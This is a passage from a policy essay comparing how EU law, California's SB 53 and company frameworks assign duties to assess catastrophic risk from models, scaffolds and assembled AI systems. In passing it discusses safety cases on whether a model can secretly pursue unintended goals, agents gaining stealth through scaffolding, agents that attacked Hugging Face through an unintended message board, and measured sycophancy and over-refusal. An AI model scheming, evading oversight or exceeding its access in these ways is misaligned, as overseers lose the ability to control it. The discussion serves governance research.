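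| An open-weight model extended by a small group | Indirect. Trigger: model above 10^25. Assessed: the original model. Duty-bearer: its developer. Articles 51 and 55 | Not covered. No trigger met, object or duty-bearer. Section 22757.11(i) | Indirect, if the developer has a framework. Trigger: publishing the weights. Assessed: the model, also after fine-tuning. Duty-bearer: its developer. OpenAI's rule on open weights |
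| A developer's internal system | Covered, if the developer also sells the model in the EU. Trigger: model above 10^25. Assessed: the model and risks from its use. Duty-bearer: the developer. Articles 2 and 55(1)(b) | Covered. Trigger: internal use of a model above 10^26, then revenue. Assessed: risks from that use. Duty-bearer: the developer. Section 22757.12(a)(4), (a)(10) and (d) | Covered. Trigger: a substantial extension (OpenAI) or significantly greater risk (Anthropic). Assessed: the system or model. Duty-bearer: the developer. OpenAI's rule on agentic systems; Anthropic's risk reports |

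An outside firm never has to assess catastrophic risk merely because it assembled a powerful system. It might have to if it also develops models, or if its product is high-risk in the EU and the danger is among the risks that Article 9 covers. Otherwise, either the company that trained the model has the duty or no one does.

When a firm builds an agent that uses a developer's API, the developer still has a duty in California. Opening the API counts as deployment there, so the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by then. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, so the firm that built the agent could report one, although it doesn't have to.

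The forty small models fall outside all of this. California encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. In the EU, the models' providers would have to document them and publish summaries of the training data, but a regulator would learn little from these about what the forty could do together. OpenAI's framework goes further than either law here. But California requires a company to follow its framework only for frontier models, so the state probably couldn't penalise OpenAI for failing to test a system that contained none.

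The open-weight model is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so its treatment depends heavily on the figure each legislature chose. The EU relieves providers of open-source models of some duties, but PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that these exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The model's developer must therefore evaluate it. The small group is very unlikely to become a provider itself, because it couldn't afford further training on the scale the Commission's guidelines suggest. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that if a richer group did train the model on that scale, both it and the original provider might have duties.

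The EU entry for internal systems is the least certain in the table. Article 55 refers to risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, which seems to include what a company does internally. But the Act applies mainly to companies that place models or systems on the EU market, or whose AI produces output that people use there. If an American developer kept its best model for its own researchers in California, California's law would plainly apply, but it is doubtful that the EU Act would.

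### The base model as a ceiling

Defenders of model-level rules accept most of this table but mainly argue that its gaps don't matter much, because the most capable systems still contain a leading model, and what that model can do limits what any scaffold can achieve. If the rules cover the model, its developer can test the uses that people are likely to make of it, monitor what they do and cut off anyone who misuses it.

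This argument is strong partly because training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies do it, whereas thousands of firms build products on those models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to identify the few products that extend what AI can do. A regulator with a hundred staff could get to know every leading developer but couldn't inspect every agent.

Each of the developer's controls also catches some of what the others miss. Suppose tests reveal 70 per cent of a model's dangerous uses in time for the developer to prevent them, and monitoring catches 80 per cent of the rest before they do harm. Then 6 per cent get through (0.3 × 0.2). In practice the figure would probably be higher, because the monitors may also fail to recognise a use that the testers didn't foresee. Anthropic found and banned the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025, but only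 after the group had broken into several organisations.

An unforeseen scaffold is therefore a problem for monitoring as well as testing. Gardhouse and colleagues think restricting access and releasing a model in stages are among the more promising safeguards, but these do little once a customer has access.

But the larger difficulty is that the defence can mean two things. It may mean that the *most capable* systems contain a covered model. The record so far mostly supports this. Or it may mean that every system capable of catastrophe contains one, which is what the rules need if they are to leave no gap. Let *D* be the ability that some catastrophe requires, and let *S* be the ability of the best system that anyone can build from uncovered models. The rules cover every system capable of that catastrophe only while

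*S* < *D*

We cannot tell whether *S* has reached *D* by looking at the most capable system in the world, which may be far above *S*. For a known weapon or a familiar kind of cyberattack, *D* stays roughly the same unless defences improve, while *S* rises every year.

Even so, rules about leading models would give some warning. Suppose that the first model to reach *D* takes *C* operations to train, and that the computation needed for the same ability then falls by a factor of *k* each year. A model with that ability will stay above a fixed threshold for

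years of coverage = log(*C* / threshold) / log(*k*)

If *C* is 3 × 10^26 and the requirement falls threefold each year, the Californian threshold covers the ability for one year and the European presumption covers it for about three. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, they cover it for about six months and 18 months respectively. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 matters more than it seems to when a law passes. The calculations also leave out scaffolds. A scaffold worth three times the training compute would remove California's margin immediately, because a model trained with 10^26 operations could then do the same work.

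A year's warning could be valuable if governments and companies used it to fix software or tighten controls on dangerous materials. Goemans and colleagues want other rules to complement those on models. But the warning is useful only if the developer's tests were good enough to detect the ability when it first appeared.

### Small models and open weights

Developers lose two of their three controls when they publish a model's weights. They can test the model beforehand, but afterwards they can't see what people do with it or take it back. With the figures used above, testing would still prevent at most 70 per cent of the dangerous uses, and nothing would stop the rest. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that model-level rules depend largely on closed models staying ahead of open ones. If a closed model refuses someone's request, they might try to trick it, or they might download an open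 model and give it more time to run.

The gap is widest for small open models. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that compute thresholds exclude models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, although these models are becoming more capable and more dangerous. All the models he considers fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. He estimates that people could use them to run fraud and disinformation campaigns on hardware that is easy to buy.

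He also argues that governments can't simply lower their thresholds. He measured the computation needed for several ordinary tasks, such as predicting the structure of proteins and transcribing calls, and found that each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

That argument concerns limits on the computing people use to *run* AI, including export controls on chips. The thresholds in the AI Act and the American laws count the computation used in *training*, so a legislature could lower them without taking away anyone's chips. But this would have a similar drawback. To include the forty small models, the EU would have to set its threshold below 2.7 × 10^24. It would then presume that a great many ordinary models pose systemic risk, and their developers would have to pay for tests or argue for an exemption, an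 expense the compute threshold was meant to spare them.

Puri shows that these models escape the thresholds, but not that they can cause a catastrophe. He concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size can carry out even the campaigns he describes. Most of those campaigns would also fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires enormous harm from a single incident. A fraud that takes a few thousand dollars from each of many victims does serious harm, but the legislature didn't write SB 53 to prevent it. The gap for that kind of harm already exists and is more or less deliberate. There will also be a gap for catastrophes once a system built from small models reaches *D*, but we can't tell from Puri's evidence when that will be.

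Requiring assemblers to assess their own systems would do little about this case. A small group working on its own computers doesn't need an account with anyone, and the authorities would have no reason to know the group existed.

### Legal gaps and weak tests

People often say that a dangerous system "escapes the rules" when they mean that somebody tested it badly. One way to tell a gap in the law from bad testing is to imagine that everyone with a legal duty carries it out as well as present methods allow. If nobody would examine the system or its models even then, the law has a gap. If a careful tester would have found the danger, the law covers the case and the problem is the testing.

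By this standard, the forty small models are a legal gap in California, because a developer could comply fully without testing them. The agent built through an API is mainly a testing problem, because the model's developer must assess the model and could give it a terminal and ten hours to work. But California's law also lets the developer test the model with a plain prompt and ten minutes, which would probably not satisfy the EU's Code of Practice.

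The dangerous pair of models from the previous section could belong to either group. The EU requires a provider whose model poses systemic risk to keep assessing it, so a good tester might try the two models together once the second comes out. In California, the first developer must publish another assessment only when it releases a new or substantially modified model itself, so a competitor's release doesn't trigger the duty.

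Some critics would blame the law for much of what looks like poor testing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that even a reliable, standardised test of a model can't adequately reveal harms that come from the combination of a model and its use. It calls this a "framing trap", a term from Selbst and colleagues for leaving out the people and institutions around a technology. The paper makes the same criticism of SB 1047, because the bill called for developers to judge whether a model could cause critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it. If this is right, better tests won't be enough while the law requires testing the wrong thing.

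How much can be learned by testing a model alone depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can't show whether loan officers will trust a credit tool too much, because that depends on the bank. Whether an agent can break into a widely used type of server depends much less on who is running the agent, so the model's developer can learn something about thousands of possible customers from one good test. Most of the catastrophic abilities that these rules concern are like the server attack, though an attack that needs an expert's judgement at several points also depends partly on the user.

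The distinction also affects what a remedy can achieve. Giving testers more time and better scaffolds would not help with the forty small models as long as nobody has to test them. And if a legislature made the firm with the API agent responsible for assessing it, but accepted a ten-minute test with a plain prompt, no one would know what the agent could do, even though two companies would have duties.

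## Proposals to assess the assembled system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model does not have access to. A model that reliably refused to help phishers would therefore have to refuse to write emails.

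The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about safety, and much of it doesn't apply to dangerous *ability*. Whether an email does harm depends on who sends it and why, but an attacker's motives don't affect whether an attack on a server works. The scaffold, tools and running time do affect it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more testing of this kind of ability. They want red teams (testers who try to make an AI do harm) to build stronger attack "pipelines", which are assembled systems, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would use the results mostly to improve defences outside the AI, such as email scanners.

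The phishing example also shows a limit of rules on systems, because a firm that sells an email assistant usually has no more information than the model about what a customer's link leads to. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for or against either don't help.

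### Which providers would have to test

Goemans and colleagues propose what they call system governance. If a company builds a coding assistant or general-purpose agent that is significantly more capable than its base model, it would take on at least some responsibility for managing the risk. It could run evaluations and apply safeguards, much as model developers do now. They think this matters most for systems optimised for coding, cybersecurity or machine-learning research. Providers of language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents would mostly have no duties beyond those in existing law.

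The proposal is brief and doesn't explain how to tell the two groups apart. The obvious method is circular, because a provider would have to test its system to find out whether testing is required.

A regulator could avoid this problem with a quick first filter based on facts the provider already knows. The regulator could ask whether the product is for one of the three sensitive fields, how long it can run without a person's approval, and whether the provider advertises that it outperforms its base model. A firm that claims a 20-point improvement on its website has presumably measured it. But a filter that relied only on such claims would give firms an incentive not to publicize improvements, much as a trigger based on dangerous capability gives developers an incentive not to test.

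For the remaining providers, the rule would have to define where one system ends, how much added ability counts, and which later changes require a new test.

### Where one system ends

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and couldn't tell whether the "AI model" it covered was the language model alone or also included a scaffold, long-term memory, tools and filters.

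*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, would begin with an inventory of every tool, service and resource that an agent can reach at each stage of its work. For a group of agents, the inventory would also include the resources they share and the ways they communicate. It would have to include access that the developer did not intend. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board that OpenAI never intended them to have.

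An inventory of a system's parts also needs a limit, because an agent with a web browser can reach much of the internet. The EU's draft joint-assessment test covers parts that together influence a decision, which suits hiring software better than hacking. The inventory could instead include whatever the agent can use without a person approving each use. For the bank's repair agent, that would include its terminal and its second model, but not a live server that only the engineer can open.

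The right system boundary also depends on what the assessor wants to know. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work beside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Barrett and colleagues included the model, RobotCorp's scaffold, the agent's permissions, the software that monitors its code, and the robots' own protections against bad code in the system. They left out the internet and the base agent as Google supplies it, because RobotCorp was vouching only for its own configured copy.

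That boundary is sensible for deciding whether RobotCorp can safely use the agent, but it would be a poor one for judging how dangerous the agent could be elsewhere, because someone else could leave out the monitoring, just as they could leave out Fable 5's filters.

### How much added ability counts

Suppose a regulator has a set of 100 hacking tasks and considers a system dangerous if it can complete more than half of them. A developer tests its model in its own scaffold, and the model completes 45. A provider then builds an agent on the same model, and the agent completes 62.

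A different set of 100 tasks would have given somewhat different scores. For a system that completes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the approximate 95 per cent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The interval is about 35 to 55 per cent for the developer's result and 52 to 72 per cent for the provider's. The developer can't rule out that its model had already crossed the 50 per cent threshold, even in its own scaffold. The provider's result shows a crossing, because its whole interval is above the threshold.

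Using more tasks reduces the error due to chance but does not correct under-elicitation. About 400 tasks would have been just enough for a score of 45 per cent to rule out that the threshold had been crossed in the developer's scaffold. But even 10,000 tasks would not have revealed the provider's score of 62 per cent, because the developer never tried the provider's scaffold.

The ability that the provider added is harder to measure than either score. The difference is 17 points, but if the two tests used different tasks, the interval runs from about 3 to 31 points. Using the same tasks can narrow the interval to about 10 to 24 points, if the agent completed all 45 tasks that the developer's version did and 17 more.

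The two companies would also need to present and score the tasks in the same way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that models scored 9.2 points higher on a general-knowledge test when the questions were multiple-choice than when they were open-ended. The two formats were scored differently, so the gap reflects the combined effect of format and scoring. A difference of that size between the developer's test and the provider's could account for more than half of the 17 points.

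Goemans and colleagues compare a system with its base model. Used alone, this comparison would pick out some of the wrong systems. An agent that raised a score from 5 to 22 per cent would add 17 points without coming near the threshold, while one that raised it from 48 to 54 would add only 6 points and cross it. The result also depends on how hard the developer tried to get a high score from the base model. If the developer had tried harder and reached 60 per cent, the provider would have added only 2 points. Exempting the provider might then be reasonable, since the developer would already need stronger safeguards for the model. But if a developer was careless, many of its customers could appear to have built exceptional systems. It seems better to test whether a system crosses the threshold, and to use added ability only as a reason to run that test.

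Some systems will also appear to cross the threshold by luck. Suppose a provider tries 20 scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent on such tasks. If their errors are independent, there is about a 44 per cent chance that at least one will score 60 or more and so appear to cross it. Retesting the best scaffold on new tasks would remove most of this error.

### Which changes need a new test

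RobotCorp's safety case is meant to last three months and cover only a specified configuration. If the company moved from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent would not be allowed to add code to the product until RobotCorp repeated the validation. This rule is strict but clear, and it suits a company that decides when to update its model. A provider that uses a model through an API may not know that the developer has changed it, so the rule would have to require the developer to give notice.

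A less demanding rule could require a new test only for the changes most likely to matter: a new model, a tool that lets the agent reach something new, a large increase in running time, or permission to start other agents. This would exempt most changes to the system prompt, including some important ones. In the AlienChat case, for example, the court's reasoning depended partly on how the makers had changed the prompt.

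Small changes can also add up. Suppose five updates each raise a system's score by 4 points. If the provider tests each version on 100 new tasks and compares it with the previous version, it will miss even a 10-point improvement about two times in three, so it could easily see nothing unusual while the score rises by 20 points. It would do better to compare each version with the last one that was fully assessed.

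The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had a related objection to relying on scheduled tests. If a model stays below an alert level, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next test will stay below the dangerous level. But the safety case depended partly on Gemini's limited awareness of its own situation, and the reviewers pointed out that developers are trying to improve that awareness because it makes products more useful. They wanted the company to state what behaviour would show that the safety case no longer held. A system provider could do the same, for example by agreeing to retest if its agent completed a kind of attack it had previously failed to complete.

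### Who tests, and what they need to know

The provider knows the scaffold, and the developer knows the model and usually has more experience testing for dangerous abilities, but neither has much reason to search hard for them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that builds the strongest possible attack system may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that people could use for attacks. They want third parties to lead this work. Developers do sometimes report unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it placed its model Astra at the Critical level. But OpenAI could respond by limiting access, while a small firm with one product might have to choose between reporting that its system had crossed a threshold and staying in business.

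*The Factory Gate Fallacy* disputes the idea that AI safety experts should mostly work at the few laboratories that train frontier models, and cites incidents in 2026 in which agents affected real people and infrastructure. These incidents are a good reason to put some safety expertise in the firms that build agents, but every such firm doesn't therefore need its own tests for weapons-related capabilities. An independent laboratory could hold the sensitive tasks, run them on each firm's system and report the results.

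Whoever runs the tests needs more from the developer than a statement that the model is below the threshold, because a model that scored 45 per cent and one that scored 5 would both be below it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers publish detailed model cards and explain the purpose and limits of their tests. In the worked example, the provider would need to know the score, the scaffold, the time limit, the number of attempts and which kinds of task the model failed. A provider whose scaffold is designed for the kinds of task the model failed would then know it had a problem to investigate.

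Barrett and colleagues propose that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, as makers of safety-critical parts do in the car and railway industries. The safety case would describe the conditions under which the developer's claims hold, what the customer must do to maintain those conditions, and how the model can fail or be attacked. It would also give the results of capability tests and identify the configuration they apply to.

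They found that Google DeepMind's published case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google under Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also covered only severe harm, which the outside reviewers took to include losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Goemans and colleagues' model cards would be easier to produce than a component safety case, but the customer would have to work out much more for itself.

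The provider also needs to share information with the developer, because the provider's score of 62 per cent suggests that other customers could do as well. But the scaffold may be the provider's main commercial secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that commercial sensitivities can complicate joint testing of companies' agents. A rule could allow the provider to report its score, the kind of task and the computation used without handing over the code. This would at least give the developer reason to reassess the model.

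### Safety cases and standards for whole systems

A team of four spent 12 weeks developing the RobotCorp case, with help from a team leader and the method's inventor. They couldn't make a convincing argument for the original plan, so they widened the system to include more safeguards. They also changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

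Their working papers list 18 reasons why the argument might fail, most of them unresolved. One, which they rated high in severity, is that scaffolds, tools, memory and accumulated context could give the agent a capacity for stealth that tests of the model had missed. The company and its evidence are imaginary, so the exercise can't show whether such an argument would prevent accidents, but it does show that writing one can make people notice gaps that a benchmark score wouldn't reveal.

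The work is slow. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case, a single published argument, took about four person-months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that agents lack the clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing that older safety cases, such as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, rely on. It offers reusable templates that could make a case quicker to write and check, but each provider would still have to collect evidence about its own product.

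There is more practical experience with testing assembled systems for security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes automated attacks on Nvidia's AI-Q Research Assistant in an isolated environment and comes with records of more than 10,000 attack and defence runs. Testing a complete working agent in this way is much closer to what system governance requires than testing a bare model. But the attacks were mainly attempts to make the assistant misbehave, so they would not necessarily reveal whether someone could use a well-behaved assistant to do something dangerous.

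American work on standards has a similar emphasis. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, began an initiative on AI agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. CAISI has also asked companies how they measure their agents' security, and MeriTalk quotes its concern about hijacking and backdoors. Standards on these subjects would help the bank stop outsiders from taking over its repair agent, but they would not address whether the agent would be too dangerous under its owner's control.

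The Singapore document says that agents need different evaluation methods from ordinary models. It cites Microsoft's view that testers should use open-ended scenarios, and test more deeply and more often as an agent becomes more capable. This advice is sensible, but two laboratories could both follow it and still get results as different as 45 and 62 per cent.

### Limits on agency

Some researchers would limit how independently a system can act, as well as test what it can do. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three parts. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without asking a person. *Goal persistence* is how far it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

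They propose to control each part with an "agency slider". As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers would train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates from the activations how persistent the model is being, for example. Another probe would supply a direction in which to push the activations:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the network, *v* is the direction and α is the strength of the push. A controller would adjust α until the estimate matched the chosen setting. An agent that helps run critical infrastructure might have low settings for rigidity and independence but a high setting for persistence, so that it reliably finishes its work.

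If the measurements worked, regulators could require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive industries and impose an absolute ceiling. Insurers could also charge more to cover agents with higher agency settings. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiments with agency sliders and say the approach needs validation. They build on earlier research in which a similar method changed a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and wealth. An assumption about a user's age seems much easier to find in a network than persistence over a ten-hour task.

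The proposal also aims to control agency, which it describes as a property of the system, but its probes examine the model. A scaffold that restarts the model each time it gives up makes the system persistent even if the model isn't, without necessarily changing the probe's reading. A provider that uses a model through an API usually can't adjust the model's activations, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the controller out.

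Limiting agency may help to prevent accidents and loss of control, but it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a human operator can supply the persistence that the system lacks. Limits on tools, permissions and running time have the same weakness, but providers can apply them today and inspectors can check them. The Singapore document describes guidance from Amazon's cloud business under which agents start with mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when the system detects a security event.

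### Six thousand configurations

The main objection to assessing systems is that there are too many of them. With 10 models, 20 scaffolds and 30 sets of tools, there are

10 × 20 × 30 = 6,000 configurations

Testing each configuration on 100 tasks would take 600,000 attempts and, at $10 an attempt, cost $6 million. Each new model would add 600 configurations, and allowing pairs of different models would add 27,000.

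System governance avoids part of this problem because each provider would test only what it sells. A firm with one coding agent has one configuration to assess, or a handful if customers can choose the model. The 6,000 configurations are mainly a problem for a developer that wants to know what all its customers could build, and for a regulator deciding which configurations to examine.

Gringras provides evidence against assuming that every part adds a fixed number of points. If it did, 58 well-chosen tests would be enough to predict the rest: one for a starting configuration, and one for each of the other 9 models, 19 scaffolds and 29 tool sets. Gringras tested six models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored more than 60,000 responses. Averaged over the models and tests, two scaffolds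 lowered measured safety by 0.8 points each, within the two-point margin he had chosen in advance as negligible. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and often dropped the multiple-choice options in doing so, lowered it by 7.3 points.

Some models' scores changed much more than the averages did. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. His study tested behaviour, not dangerous abilities, and he built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. But the earlier comparisons of harnesses also support his conclusion.

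Testers could instead choose representative configurations. If they test 60 of the 6,000 at random and none crosses the threshold, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 300 of the others do. If six configurations are dangerous, a random sample of 60 has about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Testers shouldn't choose at random, because attackers won't. They could start with the strongest model, five good scaffolds and four sets of tools, which makes 20 configurations, and then try to improve whichever does best. This will probably find most of the ability that comes from generally good parts, though it could miss an odd pairing that works unexpectedly well.

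Engineers in other fields often certify parts separately and then reason about how they fit together. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, sketch a version of this for AI agents, in which each layer of protection guarantees, with some probability, what the next layer assumes. If the first of the three guarantees holds 99 per cent of the time, and each later one holds 99 per cent of the time when those before it do, all three hold about 97 per cent of the time. In the best case, testers could certify 60 parts instead of 6,000 combinations. But Bensalem and colleagues don't settle how to extend the method to groups of agents or what happens when conditions change after release. The method also suits restrictions better than abilities. An engineer may be able to guarantee that an agent can't send money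 without approval, but it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that a model with a new debugger won't find an unknown software flaw.

A safety margin allows for configurations that nobody has tested. If the developer in the worked example had used a margin of 10 points, it would have treated 40 per cent as the threshold, and its model's score of 45 would have required stronger safeguards before the provider built anything. But the provider's scaffold added 17 points, so a model that scored 35 per cent could still have crossed the original threshold of 50 without triggering those safeguards. To allow for a gain of 34 points, as large as the gaps on the HAL leaderboard, the developer would have to treat any model above 16 per cent as dangerous. A moderate margin seems worthwhile as protection against ordinary improvements. Requiring the few providers who build exceptional scaffolds to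 run their own tests would be less burdensome than widening the margin to cover them.

Monitoring after release can find configurations that testers never considered. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to recognise misuse afterwards than to build a model that refuses it, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account and may already know about a real attack. They suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. These standards would not cover people who run open models on their own computers, but they would help testers choose better configurations to test. Testers could add each unexpected scaffold that monitoring finds to the 20 configurations in the next round. The developer could also use the gap between its own score and that scaffold's to set a more realistic margin.

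## Proposals to regulate companies, computing services or agents

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies that spend enough on AI, which would mostly avoid the need to decide when a model or system is new. Other proposals would place duties on businesses that rent out computing power, or set rules for how AI agents identify themselves and what they can access.

### Spending as the trigger

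Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on advanced general-purpose models would count, so a bank could spend any amount on fraud-detection software without reaching the threshold. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computation.

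Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that a regulator can follow a company's spending more easily than its training runs. Counting training compute means deciding whether to include the computation that produced synthetic training data, or the work lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If one model produces a much more efficient design for the next, someone must also decide whether the first model's computation counts towards the second's total. They think each of these questions has too many plausible answers, and that different states might choose different ones. A spending trigger would need accounting rules too, for example on computing that a cloud company supplies in exchange for shares, but tax authorities already deal with similar questions about research spending.

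Companies also change more slowly than their products. Brundage points out that, by the time he wrote, each leading developer had publicly revised its safety policy at most four times but had launched more than four systems over the same period. An inspector with limited time could therefore learn more by checking whether a company follows its policy than by rushing to examine every launch.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine. American law regulates many financial firms as firms, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The law can approve drugs one at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous through something its maker does after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banking seems right for a model on its developer's servers, where safety depends on monitoring and security that could lapse at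 any time. It fits a model with published weights less well, because the developer can do little about the model after release.

They also give the example of a developer with two models. The stronger model can act as a highly skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous, non-public data about making biological weapons. The weaker model is much less capable but has some of this data. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone. A rule that applied only to the stronger model might leave the weaker one unexamined, whereas a duty covering all the developer's activities would include the pair.

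The example works because one company holds both models. In the earlier example, models A and B, which are good at different steps of a harmful task, came from different developers. Each developer could fully report its own activities to regulators without mentioning the combination.

### Reporting without defining a new model

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company might have to report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying. It would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and the tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the company described the decision as creating a new model or system or as changing an old model.

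If a covered developer sold the bank's repair agent and raised its time limit from ten minutes to ten hours, the developer would have to judge whether the change was likely to make the agent substantially more capable. Nobody would need to decide whether it was still the same agent. The question of capability is more useful but hardly easier, and the developer would still be the one answering it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new abilities would remain difficult. Regular reports would at least limit the damage from a wrong answer, because the developer would have to reassess the agent a few months later.

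They would treat model specs, which describe how a model should behave, in much the same way. The law could require an up-to-date spec for every model or system available to the public and let the company decide whether to write one document or several.

A company could submit all these reports on time and still have tested its models badly. Goemans and colleagues warn that rules on organisations can turn into a formality, and that licensing in particular may protect established companies from competitors. They would use company policies for more specific purposes, such as extra review before a model is deployed with extended reasoning. To counter empty compliance, Brundage would have outsiders read internal documents and interview staff. He also suggests "organizational safety cases", which would include the safety cases for a company's systems and add evidence about its security, its use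 of computing power and whether staff would report violations.

### Subsidiaries and small groups

A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to escape the law by splitting its work among three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Courts can hold a company's owners responsible for its obligations, and bankruptcy courts can combine the debts and assets of related companies. Labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a firm. Because only five to ten American companies are developing frontier AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any sham to be obvious.

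This is a good response to deliberate evasion, and the state laws already add affiliates' revenue together. But it doesn't help when independent companies combine their work for ordinary commercial reasons. Three separate businesses trained the repair agent's model, built its scaffold and operate it, and probably only the one that trained the model spends close to $1 billion on AI.

The trigger would also miss some very capable small developers. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the training run of 10^26 operations described earlier would cost about $140 million, and training the forty small models would cost about $150 million. Unless the company spent more than five times as much again on staff, experiments and other work, it would stay below $1 billion, and the trigger would miss the forty-model system just as the compute thresholds do. A group that downloads an open-weight model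 and writes a scaffold for it might spend only a few thousand dollars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but argue that it would still be necessary because the leading companies would keep creating new risks. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. A separate set of company rules might work if a manageable number of firms held the dangerous systems, but they doubt that this situation would last. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation.

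They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models. Goemans and colleagues also want to strengthen society's defences, and mention a US policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing anything about the AI that helped write it.

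### A model trigger with company-wide duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which the law applies to a company once it trains one large model, but the duties cover all of the company's risky activities. The trigger might be a model trained with 10^26 operations, or one whose training compute cost at least $100 million. A legislature could also combine the compute test with a minimum level of spending. The table applies three of these triggers to four imaginary companies.

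| Company | Spending above $1 billion | A model above 10^26 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $3 billion a year and has trained a model above 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Spends $3 billion a year on many models below 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Has trained one model above 10^26 and spends $200 million a year | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Spends $5 million a year building agents on another company's model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

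The paper calls the hybrid a sensible intermediate step. It would extend the law to matters such as handling secret algorithms and vetting staff, but its trigger would still have the weaknesses of any rule based on models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025, before California, New York and Illinois enacted their laws. All three laws are hybrids of a sort, with duties that extend to governance, security and internal use but mostly concern the developer's frontier models. In the biological example, if only the stronger model had crossed the threshold, California would not require a separate assessment of the weaker one. The developer would have to consider the weaker model only when assessing its own use of the stronger one.

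The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, with its spending test and outside assessors, is closer to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. The EU AI Act is further from it because its heaviest duties for model providers apply to each systemic-risk model, and providers have no general duty to assess their other activities.

### The White House accord and the Australian plan

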